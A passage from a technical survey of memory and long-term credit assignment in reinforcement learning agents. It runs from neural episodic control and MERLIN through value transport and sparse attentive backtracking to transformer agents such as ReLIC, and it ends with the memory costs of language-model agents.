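If there are only two neighbours, at distances 0.1 and 1, with values of 10 and 0, their weights are 0.989 and 0.011, so the estimate is 9.89. If the distances are 3 and 4, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36. The formula therefore gives most of the weight to a close match but spreads it more evenly when nothing in the table is close.

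The agent copies new rows into the table without any gradient. The key is the network's output for the current screen, and the value comes from the rewards of the next 100 steps plus a discounted estimate for everything after them:

$$Q^{(100)}(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{j=0}^{99} \gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^{100} \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+100}, a')$$

A success can therefore affect behaviour as soon as the agent stores it. If that exact key is already in the table, the agent moves its value towards the new estimate instead of adding a row. Each table holds up to 500,000 rows. Once it is full, the agent overwrites the row that has gone longest without appearing among the neighbours.

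Gradient descent trains the convolutional network to give similar keys to situations with similar returns. Gradient descent also adjusts the stored keys and values, but more slowly than the direct updates. Each training example is a single situation with its estimated return, so the agent needs no backpropagation through time.

Pritzel and colleagues tested NEC on 57 Atari games. The table gives the median score across games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. Prioritised replay is a version of deep Q-learning that replays surprising experiences more often. Model-free episodic control is an earlier table-based agent. In this comparison, its keys came from a fixed random projection of the screen.

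| Frames (hours of play) | Deep Q-learning | Prioritised replay | Model-free episodic control | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (4.6) | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million (19) | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million (46) | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million (93) | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million (185) | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

NEC scored higher after 1 million frames than deep Q-learning did after 10 million. Prioritised replay needed about 20 million frames to match NEC's score at 4 million, but it had overtaken NEC by 40 million. By mean score, which a few very high-scoring games can dominate, prioritised replay was already ahead at 20 million.

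Part of NEC's advantage came from how it handled rewards rather than from its memory. The standard agents clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so large rewards counted the same as small ones. NEC used the true rewards and, in Ms. Pac-Man, learned to hunt enemies for large bonuses. But it also learned faster than the standard agents in Pong and Boxing, where clipping doesn't change the rewards.

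The earlier table-based agent also learned quickly, so the table probably accounts for much of the early speed. NEC's trained keys are one likely reason for its higher scores. The two agents also store different values. Ramani (2019) explains in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier agent records the highest return it has obtained from a situation, which overstates the value of an action that succeeded by luck.

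Pritzel and colleagues chose not to have NEC learn when to write to memory, because that learning can take a long time. NEC instead stores everything, so a game with 18 actions can fill 9 million table rows. Its older keys also go out of date unless the convolutional network changes slowly. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) criticises such tables for generalising poorly and combines one with an ordinary deep Q-network.

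NEC keeps its tables between episodes, whereas the Minecraft agents and the DNC start each episode with an empty memory. Keeping the tables helps NEC learn faster but does not help with partial observability. At the end of the corridor, NEC would compute the same key whichever way the sign had pointed, and so retrieve the same rows. Some of those rows record a prize for turning left and others record no prize for the same turn, so NEC could only guess, even with millions of rows.

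## 2018: MERLIN and learning across gaps longer than the gradient window

Most early memory agents followed fixed rules about where to write, but they still depended on reward to learn what to write. With a gradient window of 20 steps, a prize at step 1,000 can improve how the corridor agent searches its table and uses the result, but not what it stores at step 1. If the network leaves the sign's direction out of that row, the prize can't train the network to include it.

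Agents of this type learn to predict their future return, and this prediction does carry information across the edge of a window. At the end of each window, the agent uses it in place of the rewards it has not yet received, a substitution called bootstrapping. Over many episodes, predictions late in the corridor can therefore influence earlier ones. However, this does not help the agent store the sign. At step 20, the expected return can be the same whichever way the sign pointed, so the network can predict it perfectly without keeping the direction.

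Wayne and colleagues built an agent, MERLIN (Memory, RL and Inference Network), that can learn what to store without carrying the reward signal back to the step where it wrote to memory. It learns what to store by predicting and reconstructing its own observations. The error arises at the same step as the observation, so a short gradient window is enough.

### How MERLIN works

MERLIN has two parts. The memory-based predictor compresses observations and writes them to the table, while the policy chooses actions and can only read. In the tasks set in simulated three-dimensional rooms, each observation includes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. It also includes the agent's velocity, its previous action and reward, and sometimes a written instruction. The predictor compresses all of this into a state variable $z_t$ of 200 numbers. At each step:

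1. The predictor guesses the next state variable from the state of its LSTM and its last reads from memory. This guess, the prior, is a bell curve for each of the 200 numbers.
2. The predictor encodes the new observation and uses it to correct the prior. The corrected bell curves are called the posterior, and MERLIN draws $z_t$ from them at random.
3. The policy, which has an LSTM of its own, receives $z_t$, reads the table with one key and chooses an action.
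4. The predictor's LSTM receives $z_t$ and the action, and reads the table with three keys.
5. The predictor writes $z_t$ into the next empty row.

All the reads use content-based addressing. With $q_t$ for the posterior and $p_t$ for the prior, the predictor's loss at each step is

$$-\log p(o_t, R_t \mid z_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

The first term measures how well decoder networks can rebuild the observation $o_t$ from $z_t$ alone, and how well another network can predict the return $R_t$. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the observation moved the posterior away from the prior. If both distributions for one number are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is half the squared distance between their means. With a posterior centred on 2, the penalty is 2 if the prior is centred on 0, and zero if the prior is also centred on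 2. The predictor can lower this penalty by recalling earlier events that help it predict the next observation, so the loss trains its memory reads as well as its encoding.

In the corridor, the decoders can reconstruct the sign at step 1 only if $z_1$ contains it, so the predictor learns to include it from the reconstruction error at that step. $z_1$ then stays in row 1 of the memory. At step 1,000, the policy only has to learn from the reward which key to use and how to act on the result, and both fall inside the gradient window.

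This scheme assumes that information that helps rebuild an observation will also be useful later. But a sign covering 8 by 8 pixels takes up less than 2% of the image, so the predictor could omit it and still score well. Wayne and colleagues included the return prediction partly for this reason, so that the state variable would favour information relevant to reward. They tried weights for this term from 0.1 to 1,000. The agent performed well over a broad middle range, but the state variable left out information about reward at very low weights and information from the other senses at very high ones. The agent that produced the clearest images did not perform best.

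Each row has a second half, also of 200 numbers, which MERLIN fills in afterwards with a weighted average of the state variables that followed. Wayne and colleagues call this retroactive memory updating. In most tasks, the next state variable gets a weight of 0.04 and each later one gets 0.96 times the weight of the one before, so about 64% of the total weight falls on the next 25 steps. A row written at a doorway can therefore also indicate that the agent reached a goal soon afterwards. In one task, the agent had to consume objects to learn which ones gave positive rewards. A simple classifier could tell whether an object was good with 93% accuracy from the second half of a row written just before the agent first consumed it, compared with 63% from the first half.

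When the table is full, MERLIN overwrites the row with the lowest usage, which is the sum of all the read weights the row has received. These sums never decay, unlike the usage scores of Santoro and colleagues, so a row written a moment ago is more likely to be overwritten than one that has collected small read weights for thousands of steps.

### What MERLIN leaves out

Wayne and colleagues describe their memory as a simplification of the differentiable neural computer (DNC). The table below lists the changes.

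| In the DNC | In MERLIN | What MERLIN saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link matrix records the order of writes | No links, and all reads are by content | The $N^2$ entries and their update at every step | Stepping through memories in order |
| The network sorts rows by usage and learns gates for writing, allocating and freeing | Each write goes to the next empty row, or to the least-read row when the table is full | The sort at every step, and learning when and where to write | Skipping dull observations and revising old rows |
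| The controller emits an erase vector and an add vector | The state variable goes into the table unchanged | Learning from reward what to write, and most of the copies of the table during training | Storing only what the task requires |

With three read heads and rows of 400 numbers, a DNC controller would output 2,418 settings per step. MERLIN's predictor outputs 1,203, all of them keys and key strengths, but its lookups take no less computation. The second half of each row partly makes up for MERLIN's lack of temporal links, because a read that retrieves an event also returns a blurred record of what came next.

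### What the experiments found

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN mainly with two agents that learned everything from reward. RL-LSTM had no external memory. RL-MEM had a table with as many rows as MERLIN's and also filled one row per step, but its controller learned which vector to store from reward alone.

The first test was the children's card game Memory, with eight pairs of cards face down on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent turned over one card at a time and scored a point for turning over two matching cards one after the other. It had 24 moves, the most that a perfect player would need. The program slightly rotated, shifted and enlarged each picture every time it appeared. MERLIN found an optimal strategy, while RL-LSTM and RL-MEM could not solve the game. In one recorded game, MERLIN read the memory row for a matching card one step before it turned that card over.

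MERLIN also did better than the DNC agent, which Wayne and colleagues ran only on this game. The result is weak evidence of how a DNC would do in long episodes, because the agent did not need to reuse memory rows or recall cards in the order it had seen them.

In the navigation tasks, the agent had 90 seconds to reach a goal in an unfamiliar maze as often as possible. After each visit, it reappeared at a random place. The table gives the average number of visits. The human scores come from two professional game testers who had practised each task.

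| Task | MERLIN | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mazes | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline to steer by | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Larger mazes | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

RL-MEM did no better than RL-LSTM on any of the four tasks, so a table of 1,350 rows did not help an agent that had not learned what to store in it. MERLIN's three predictor heads specialised. One read memories of places just ahead of the agent, another read memories of the goal, and the third often read memories of doorways on the way to the goal.

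The longest task lasted six minutes and placed the agent in one of three circular arenas, distinguished by wall colour. Each had a hidden platform in a different place. After finding a platform, the agent moved to a randomly chosen arena, so it had to remember where the platform was in each one. MERLIN learned to explore each arena once and, on later visits, go straight to its platform. It learned this with a gradient window of 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, which is less than 0.4% of the episode.

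A third task tested whether MERLIN would remember things that had no value when it saw them. The agent first collected apples in a T-shaped maze with a different object in each arm. It then collected more apples along a corridor, which took longer than the gradient window. When it returned to the maze, the doors to the arms were closed and a glass box displayed one of the two objects. It could open one door, gaining 10 points if the displayed object was behind it and losing 3 otherwise. MERLIN learned the task, while the agents trained only by reward chose at random. When MERLIN saw the glass box, its policy mostly read a memory row from when the agent had first approached the displayed object.

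Wayne and colleagues also removed parts of MERLIN one at a time. It depended heavily on its table and on being trained to predict both the observations and the return. Removing the retroactive updates did the least harm, slowing learning and slightly reducing the final scores.

### How strong is the case against end-to-end training?

Wayne and colleagues argue from these results that agents should not learn what to store through reward alone, which they call end-to-end reinforcement learning. They accept that this approach could work in theory with a large enough network and enough experience, but conclude that "the actual requirements are prohibitive."

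Wayne and colleagues gave RL-MEM and RL-LSTM a window of 200 steps, ten times as long, to test whether the short window had handicapped them but not MERLIN. The longer window helped on several tasks, but the two agents needed much more training and still scored below MERLIN. It did not help at all in the three arenas. However, 200 steps cover only 13 seconds of a six-minute episode, so an agent would often return to an arena long after the window had closed. The comparison therefore does not show what the full gradient could have achieved.

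The card game is better evidence on this point, because its window covered all 24 moves and RL-MEM still failed. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) later extended the result to longer episodes. Its agents saw a coloured square for five seconds, collected apples for 30 seconds, and then had to pick the same colour from four. All of them trained with gradients through the whole episode of roughly 600 steps. An agent that had to reconstruct its observations learned the task in about the same number of episodes for delays from 0 to 60 seconds. An otherwise similar agent without this requirement learned when there was no delay but did worse as the delay grew.

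The agents in these results had to learn to interpret raw images while also learning to remember them. Reward alone can be enough when the observations are simple, as it was for Ni and colleagues' transformer agents in the corridor. The case against end-to-end training is therefore strongest for agents that observe raw images, because compressing images is hard and a few rewards per episode provide little information about how to do it.

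MERLIN normally blocks the policy's gradient from entering the predictor, so that rewarded actions cannot directly change what the agent stores. On the standard navigation task, Wayne and colleagues found that removing this block made no obvious difference. They consider this a very positive result, because it means the memory works without the policy gradient. The result does not show that such gradients are harmful. It also does not show that they would be useless over a longer window, since the 20-step window let the unblocked gradient change only what the agent had stored in the last 1.3 seconds.

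MERLIN still relies partly on reward to learn what to store, since the predictor's loss includes return prediction and the agent did badly without it. The experiments support only the conclusion that a training signal available at the moment of storage can replace one that arrives much later.

MERLIN remembers what the agent happens to see, but nothing in its design rewards the agent for going to look for information, and better storage cannot solve that problem. The agents in Ni and colleagues' work had to go and look for the sign when it was behind the starting point.

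### Temporal value transport

Hung and colleagues addressed this second problem with temporal value transport. When an agent strongly recalls a past event, the algorithm increases the reward for that event by part of the return the agent now expects. The past action then gets credit as if its reward had come immediately.

Their main test, Active Visual Match, has three phases:

1. For five seconds, the agent can explore two connected rooms, one of which has a coloured square on a wall.
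2. For 30 seconds, it collects apples worth 5 points each.
3. It chooses among four coloured squares, for 10 points if it picks the colour from the first phase and 1 point otherwise.

An agent that saw the square can get 10 points in the last phase, while one that has to guess gets 3.25 on average. Collecting all the apples earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25. The policy-gradient rule multiplies the update for each early action by all the reward that follows, including the reward from the apples. The apple reward doesn't depend on whether the agent looked for the square, so its effect averages out over many episodes, but in any single episode it obscures the 6.75 points gained by looking.

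Hung and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio for the update $\Delta\theta$ that the first phase produces:

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}[\text{apple reward}] \times C + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no apples}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes and $C$ does not depend on the rewards. When the apples account for most of the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as many episodes to compensate.

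Discounting reduces the noise but also weakens the signal. With a discount factor of 0.96, the apples soon stop mattering, but a reward of 10 points 450 steps away shrinks to 0.0000001. With 0.998, about 4 of the 10 points remain, along with much of the noise from the apples.

The agent that uses temporal value transport is a simplified MERLIN. It keeps the reconstruction, the return prediction and the one row per step, but drops the prior, the posterior and the retroactive updates. Each of its three read heads uses only the 50 best-matching rows. After each episode, the algorithm changes the recorded rewards before the agent learns from them:

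1. For each read head, it finds every stretch of steps in which the key strength $\beta$ was at least 2, and picks the step $t'$ at which it was highest. It ignores reads that mainly returned something from the last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 25 steps for $\gamma = 0.96$.
2. It takes the agent's prediction of its return one step later, $\hat V_{t'+1}$, which is the first prediction that can use what the agent has just read.
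3. It shares this prediction among the earlier steps in proportion to how strongly the head read their rows:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}(t)\, \hat V_{t'+1} \qquad \text{for } t < t' - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 0.9. Row $t$ holds the state from step $t$, so the read weighting identifies which steps to credit. (One equation in the paper has this inequality reversed, but the text and the pseudocode agree with the version here.) A small penalty for key strengths above the threshold discourages the agent from triggering the mechanism unnecessarily.

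For example, in the corridor with the sign behind the starting point, the agent steps back, sees the sign at step 2 and walks to the other end. At step 998 it reads the table with a key strength of 3, and at step 999 it predicts a return of 0.95.

| Row | Read weight | Added to the reward at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.128 |
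| 990 | 0.05 | Nothing, because it is too recent |

Stepping back at step 1 now leads to a reward of 0.684 one step later. With ordinary discounting at 0.96, the prize at step 1,000 would have been worth about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ at step 1.

If the agent had not looked at the sign, it could expect a return of only about 0.48 at step 999. A read that put the same weight of 0.80 on an early row would then transport 0.35. The agent learns to look because of the difference between this amount and the amount transported when it has seen the sign, so the method requires return predictions that already differ between episodes with and without a look at the sign.

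Hung and colleagues describe how this happens in a task called Key-to-Door, where the agent can pick up a key in the first phase and needs it to open a door in the last. At first the agent picks up the key by accident in a few episodes. It then learns to recall the first phase when it reaches the door, because knowing whether it has the key improves its prediction of the return. These reads trigger the transport, which rewards picking up the key. The agent does not need the memory to choose its actions at the door, since walking towards the door is always best.

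The table summarises the results on four tasks. The comparison agents included the same agent without transport, a version that did not reconstruct its observations, and an LSTM.

| Task | What the agent has to do early on | With transport | Comparison agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Visual Match | Find the coloured square | Solved | At best about 4.5 points, slightly above guessing |
| Key-to-Door | Pick up a key | Solved | Did not reliably pick up the key |
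| Key-to-Door-to-Match | Pick up a key, then use it to see a coloured square | Solved | Matched colours at chance level |
| Latent Information Acquisition | Touch three objects to learn which are good | Usually touched all three | Without transport, touched about one |

In the third task, value had to move back twice, first from the final choice to the sight of the square, then from there to the key. The agent with transport also learned Active Visual Match faster than the agent without it did when the apples were worth nothing.

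An LSTM could solve Key-to-Door when the apple reward varied little, but its performance fell as the reward's standard deviation rose from about 5 to 19 points. The method's advantage on this task came from better credit assignment when rewards were noisy rather than from a larger memory. In the first phase, the returns the method learned from had a variance nearly 100 times smaller than the undiscounted returns.

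### Where value transport fails

The method can credit the wrong events when a task has no long delays. The journal version, *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (2019), reports slightly worse results on a task where the agent had to remember which direction went with each image. Memory helped, but the rewards came quickly, so transporting value only distorted the objective. In 2018, Hung and colleagues had also reported modestly worse performance on a goal-finding task.

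The method also cannot find a reward that the agent has never encountered. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a complicated sequence of actions before earning any reward, the agent never triggered the transport mechanism.

In their main experiments, Hung and colleagues used a gradient window as long as the episode, so unlike MERLIN's tests, theirs had no gap longer than the window. With a 20-step window, the agent would already have updated its weights on the early steps by the time of the late read. Changing the rewards for those steps afterwards would have no effect unless the agent kept the steps and learned from them again.

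Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, also criticize value transport for requiring the past event and the later read to fall within one stretch of training data. They add that it cannot divide a reward among several causes, as in their version of the game Catch, where the agent tries to catch 20 balls and learns only at the end how many it caught. Value transport sends back the whole expected return in proportion to the read weights, whether or not each recalled moment contributed to it.

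Their alternative trains a network to explain each reward as a sum of contributions from all earlier states in the episode:

$$r_t \approx g(s_t) \sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

The function $c$ estimates how much a state contributes to later reward, $b$ estimates the part of the current reward that the current state explains by itself, and the gate $g$, between 0 and 1, indicates when past contributions matter. Because $c$ depends only on the state, the agent can compute it and add it to the reward as soon as it enters that state, even if the real reward lies far beyond the window. In the corridor, the agent could receive a bonus at step 2 for seeing the sign.

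With this addition, a standard agent learned to catch all 20 balls, up from an average of 13 without it. The agent with the addition also reached human performance in the Atari game Skiing, which reports all the penalties for missed gates at the end, in under 1.5 billion steps, whereas the previous best agent had needed 43.5 billion. However, Raposo and colleagues compared the best training runs, and their results on Skiing varied widely between runs. They also acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which one gets the credit.

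### Sparse attentive backtracking

In *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*, Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2018) instead let the gradient jump across the gap. Their LSTM saves a copy of its hidden state at regular intervals, for example every ten steps. At each step, a small trained network scores all the saved states against the current one. The program then subtracts the $(K+1)$th-highest score from every score, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. With $K = 2$ and scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, subtracting 1 leaves 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the weights are 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0. The LSTM adds the weighted sum of the saved states to its hidden state.

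In the backward pass, the gradient goes from each step back through a short window, as in ordinary truncation, and also jumps directly to the few states recalled at that step. From each recalled state, it continues back through another short window, so training can also correct the processing that led up to that state. If, at step 1,000, the corridor network recalled a state saved just after the sign, the gradient would reach the processing of the sign in one jump instead of through 999 factors.

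In the main test, the network saw ten digits, waited through blank steps and then had to reproduce the digits. With 300 blank steps, an LSTM trained with the full gradient got 35.9% of the digits right, while sparse attentive backtracking with windows of ten steps and $K = 10$ got 99.9%. An LSTM with dense attention over all its past states and the full gradient reached 100%.

The sparse version did better when the test delay was longer than the training delay. The table shows the share of correct digits for networks trained with 100 blank steps. Guessing would give 12.5%.

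| Blank steps in the test | LSTM | LSTM with dense attention | Sparse attentive backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 200 | 34% | 52% | 95% |
| 400 | 21% | 20% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 12% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 12% | Out of memory | 41% |

At 5,000 steps the network got most of the digits wrong, but it clearly retained some information over a delay 50 times longer than any in training.

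Both the sparsity and the short windows around recalled states contributed to these results. With 100 blank steps and windows of five steps, the network got every digit right with $K = 5$, but only 40.5% of them when it attended to all its saved states. When Ke and colleagues stopped the gradient from flowing back beyond the recalled states, accuracy with $K = 5$ fell from 100% to 98.3%. The same change lowered accuracy from 57.9% to 49.0% with $K = 1$ and windows of one step.

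The method shortens the gradient's path, but each step still scores every saved state, so computing time grows quadratically with sequence length. Storage during training grows linearly, as it does with the full gradient. The time for the backward pass is hard to predict because a recalled state may itself depend on earlier recalled states. Ke and colleagues expect it to remain manageable if only a few past states matter.

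All their tasks provided correct answers. Hung and colleagues point out that this matters for agents because a gradient that reaches a past hidden state can improve what the network represented there, but does not train the probabilities of the actions the agent took. In the corridor with the sign behind the start, sparse attentive backtracking could teach the network to encode the sign once the agent had seen it, but the agent would still need another way to learn to step back and look.

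## 2019–2026: keeping the whole history, by attention or as text

An agent that writes selectively has to choose what to store before it is clear what later steps will require. A transformer avoids that choice by storing something for every step. Each layer appends a key and a value to its key-value cache and never changes them, so the agent needs no erase vector, write gate or list of free rows. During training, each layer can also process all the recorded steps of a finished episode in parallel.

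Attending over the whole history requires a cache that grows with each step in every layer. A small transformer with four layers, each with keys and values of 512 numbers, would store 4,096 numbers per step, or 16 kB at 4 bytes each. The cache would reach 16 MB after 1,000 steps and about 1 GB after 64,000, at which point 32 agents acting in parallel would need 34 GB. A single table with MERLIN's 400 numbers per step would take 0.1 GB per agent for the same 64,000 steps.

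### Making transformers trainable with rewards

Transformers dominated language processing before they worked as agent memories. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* that a standard transformer often did no better than acting at random. They traced the problem to how the layers pass on their input.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feedforward network. The usual design adds a part's output to its input $x$ and then normalises the sum, rescaling it to a standard average and spread. In a 12-layer network, the current observation goes through 24 of these steps before it reaches the policy, and each step initially mixes it with the output of an untrained part. Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalisation to each part's input, which leaves an unbroken path from the observation to the policy. They suggest this lets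 the agent learn behaviour that needs no memory, such as walking, before it learns to use what it remembers.

They also replaced the addition with a gate. With $y$ for the part's output and $\hat h$ for a trained combination of $x$ and $y$, the result is

$$(1 - z) \odot x + z \odot \hat h, \qquad z = \sigma(A y + B x - b)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are trained matrices. If their entries start near zero, then setting $b = 2$ makes $z$ about 0.12, so each gate initially passes on 88% of $x$. After 24 gates, about 5% of the original signal remains on the direct path. With $b = 0$, each gate would pass on half, leaving 0.000006%. In a maze task, agents with $b = 2$ learned much faster than agents with $b = 0$, which supports the explanation.

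The main test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated three-dimensional rooms. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to human performance. The capped score counts any task score above 100 as 100.

| Agent | Trained weights | Training steps | Mean score | Capped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three layers | 9 million | 10 billion | 99.3 | 84.0 |
| Standard transformer | 29 million | 10 billion | 5.0 | 5.0 |
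| Normalisation moved | 29 million | 10 billion | 107.0 | 87.4 |
| Normalisation moved, gates added | 66 million | 10 billion | 117.6 | 89.1 |
| MERLIN | Not reported | 100 billion | 115.2 | 89.4 |

A narrower gated transformer with 22 million weights still scored 111.5, so size explains only part of the gain. The gates also made training more reliable. Across 25 training settings on the maze task, the loss diverged in 16% of runs when only the normalisation was moved, and in none when gates were added too.

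The gated transformer matched MERLIN with a tenth of the experience and without reconstructing its observations. However, the two agents used different training algorithms, and the transformer's newer algorithm brought even a plain LSTM to a score of 99.3. The comparison with the LSTM is fairer because both used the same algorithm. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was largest on the tasks that depend on memory.

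Each layer of this agent stored only the last 512 steps, so the agent did not keep its whole history. Information could travel further by moving up one layer at a time, up to 12 × 512 = 6,144 steps. Gradients stopped at the stored entries, so learning what to pass along still depended on a gradient window.

### Searching chunks before steps

Full attention compares the current step with every earlier one. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, reduced the number of comparisons by searching in two stages. Their memory, HCAM, cuts the past into chunks of fixed length and summarises each chunk by the average of its entries. It then reads as follows:

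1. A query computed from the current input is compared with all the summaries, and a softmax turns the scores into a relevance $R_i$ for each chunk $i$.
2. The agent selects the $K$ most relevant chunks and runs ordinary attention over the steps inside each one.
3. It adds up the results, each multiplied by its chunk's relevance.

With $T$ steps in chunks of length $C$, one read takes about $T/C + KC$ comparisons instead of $T$. For 1,000 steps, chunks of 20 and $K = 1$, that is 70 instead of 1,000. The best chunk length is $\sqrt{T/K}$, which gives a total of $2\sqrt{KT}$, or about 500 comparisons for 64,000 steps with $K = 1$. With a fixed chunk length, as in HCAM, the number of comparisons still grows linearly with $T$, but at $1/C$ the rate of full attention. Lampinen and colleagues point out that repeatedly grouping chunks into larger chunks would make it grow only logarithmically.

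HCAM saves computation but must store every step, which its developers considered feasible up to tens of thousands of steps. It also blocks gradients from entering the memory, so a reward cannot improve what the agent stored earlier. As with MERLIN, the agent needed an extra loss for reconstructing its observations, and it did not learn the tasks without one.

In a ballet test, the agent watched up to eight dancers perform 16-step solos with pauses in between, and then had to go to the dancer who had performed a named dance. No single step identified a dance, so the agent had to recall a sequence. HCAM did well even with eight dances, while a gated transformer got worse with more dances, even when the whole performance fitted into its attention window. An LSTM did barely better than chance. In another test, objects disappeared into identical boxes, with a 30-second delay after each one. HCAM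 learned to find them, but the transformer stayed near chance even with twice as much training.

HCAM also handled longer gaps than it had trained on. Agents trained with at most two unrelated tasks between learning new object names and being tested on them could often still recall the names after ten. MERLIN performed about half as well as HCAM at navigating through street photographs. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to HCAM storing sequences rather than single vectors. Most of these comparisons rest on three training runs or fewer.

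The averages are a likely weak point. In a chunk of 20 steps, the corridor's sign contributes a twentieth of the summary, and the agent cannot read the sign if it doesn't select that chunk.

### Remembering and assigning credit

Attention, hierarchical or not, helps with memory but does not solve credit assignment. Ni and colleagues defined a length for each problem that can be worked out from a task's definition. A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that determines its actions. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of steps over which the best action earns strictly more than every other action, measured at the point in the task where that number is largest.

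In the corridor with the sign at the start, the memory length is the whole episode length, $T$. The credit assignment length is 1, because the task immediately penalises any step that isn't towards the far end. Moving the sign one step behind the start makes both lengths $T$. An agent that goes back to read the sign and one that walks straight ahead receive the same rewards until the final step, where the first can earn 1 and the second earns 0.5 on average.

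By these definitions, many earlier benchmarks mixed the two problems, so success on them does not show which ability improved. Key-to-Door, for example, needs little memory at the door but has a credit assignment length of $T$.

Transformers could remember the sign for 1,500 steps but failed at 250 steps when they had to go and look for it. They assigned credit better than LSTMs at around 100 steps. A second layer helped up to about that length, but four layers did no better than two, so larger networks of the same kind seem unlikely to solve the problem.

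The 1,500-step result also depends on simple observations and rewards. On an image-based version of Hung and colleagues' colour-matching task, transformers did slightly better than LSTMs beyond 120 steps, but both had success rates close to the one-third expected from guessing. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the rewards given for collecting apples, which make up a growing share of the total reward as the episode gets longer. On robot-control tasks that needed only a few steps of memory, transformers usually learned more slowly than LSTMs.

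### Agents with thousands of steps in view

Later agents combined long histories with changes to the learning algorithm. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) addresses in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts to an unfamiliar environment through its memory while its weights stay fixed. AMAGO trains on stored past episodes and normally attends to the entire episode. Earlier agents of this type ran several separate sequence networks in every update, which limited the length of history they could use. AMAGO uses one transformer to choose actions and predict returns, so each update needs one forward pass.

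The discount factor was another obstacle. Most agents used at most 0.99, which reduces a reward 999 steps away to 0.004% of its value. With AMAGO's usual 0.999, 37% remains. Discount factors this high tend to make learning unstable, so AMAGO learns predictions for many discount factors at once, and at least some of them provide a useful training signal at any stage.

Long histories also made attention unstable in a new way. Unlike a language model, which attends to many different patterns, an agent may learn to recall the same few steps every time. Training then keeps increasing the scores of those steps until attention becomes unstable. Grigsby and colleagues controlled this with extra normalisation and limits on the weights. They tuned AMAGO on one task from POPGym, a collection of memory tests, and used the same settings on 38 others, where it achieved the best overall results at the time.

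*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) extended full attention to 64,000 steps. A simulated robot must find a series of small objects in an unfamiliar house, using images from its camera. It has 500 steps to find each one, then restarts at a random place in the same house with its memory intact, so it should get better as it learns where things are.

ReLIC's training algorithm learns only from experience collected by the current policy. If the agent had to finish a 4,000-step history before each update, 32 simulations would generate about 130,000 steps per update. Comparable navigation agents needed about 50,000 updates, which would take more than 6 billion steps. ReLIC instead updates its weights every 256 steps, using the whole history so far as context but computing the loss only on the latest 256 steps. At the end of the history, it updates once on all the steps.

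Every update makes the cached keys and values out of date, so the program recomputes them. For a 64,000-step history with 250 updates, this means processing about 8 million steps. This is practical because a transformer can process recorded steps in parallel.

ReLIC's other addition is a sink, an extra trained key and value that Elawady and colleagues gave each layer. Softmax weights must sum to one even when nothing in the history is relevant, and the sink can take most of that weight. If 1,000 past steps all score 0 and the sink scores 10, the sink takes 96%. If its value vector is near zero, the layer then reads almost nothing. In a test in smaller houses, agents with sinks succeeded in 90% of searches after 200 million training steps, and agents without them in less than 40%.

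In unfamiliar houses, ReLIC's success rate rose from 23% on the first object to 43% after 15 searches. An LSTM and a transformer with a compressed memory started at about 10% and did not improve. A ReLIC agent trained on 4,000-step histories and tested on 32,000-step ones reached over 55% after 80 searches, although Grigsby and colleagues warn that agents can behave unpredictably on histories longer than those in training. An agent trained on 64,000-step histories kept improving over 175 searches.

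ReLIC can remember as far back as 64,000 steps, but this does not show that it can assign credit that far back. Each search ends within 500 steps and earns its own reward, so most useful actions are rewarded soon. ReLIC also starts with a trained image network whose weights stay fixed, so it does not have to learn to interpret images while it learns to remember them.

### Writing text when the history outgrows the context

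A language model used as an agent has the same kind of cache, but it stores far more numbers per step. In a model with 64 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, the cache for a history of 360,000 tokens takes 94 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on a data-centre processor commonly used to run such models. If the system discards the cache between sessions, the model has to process the whole history again.

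In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini took around 38 seconds per question with about 360,000 tokens of conversation in the prompt. Mem0, which stores short facts extracted from the conversation, took less than 0.1 seconds once it had built its memory.

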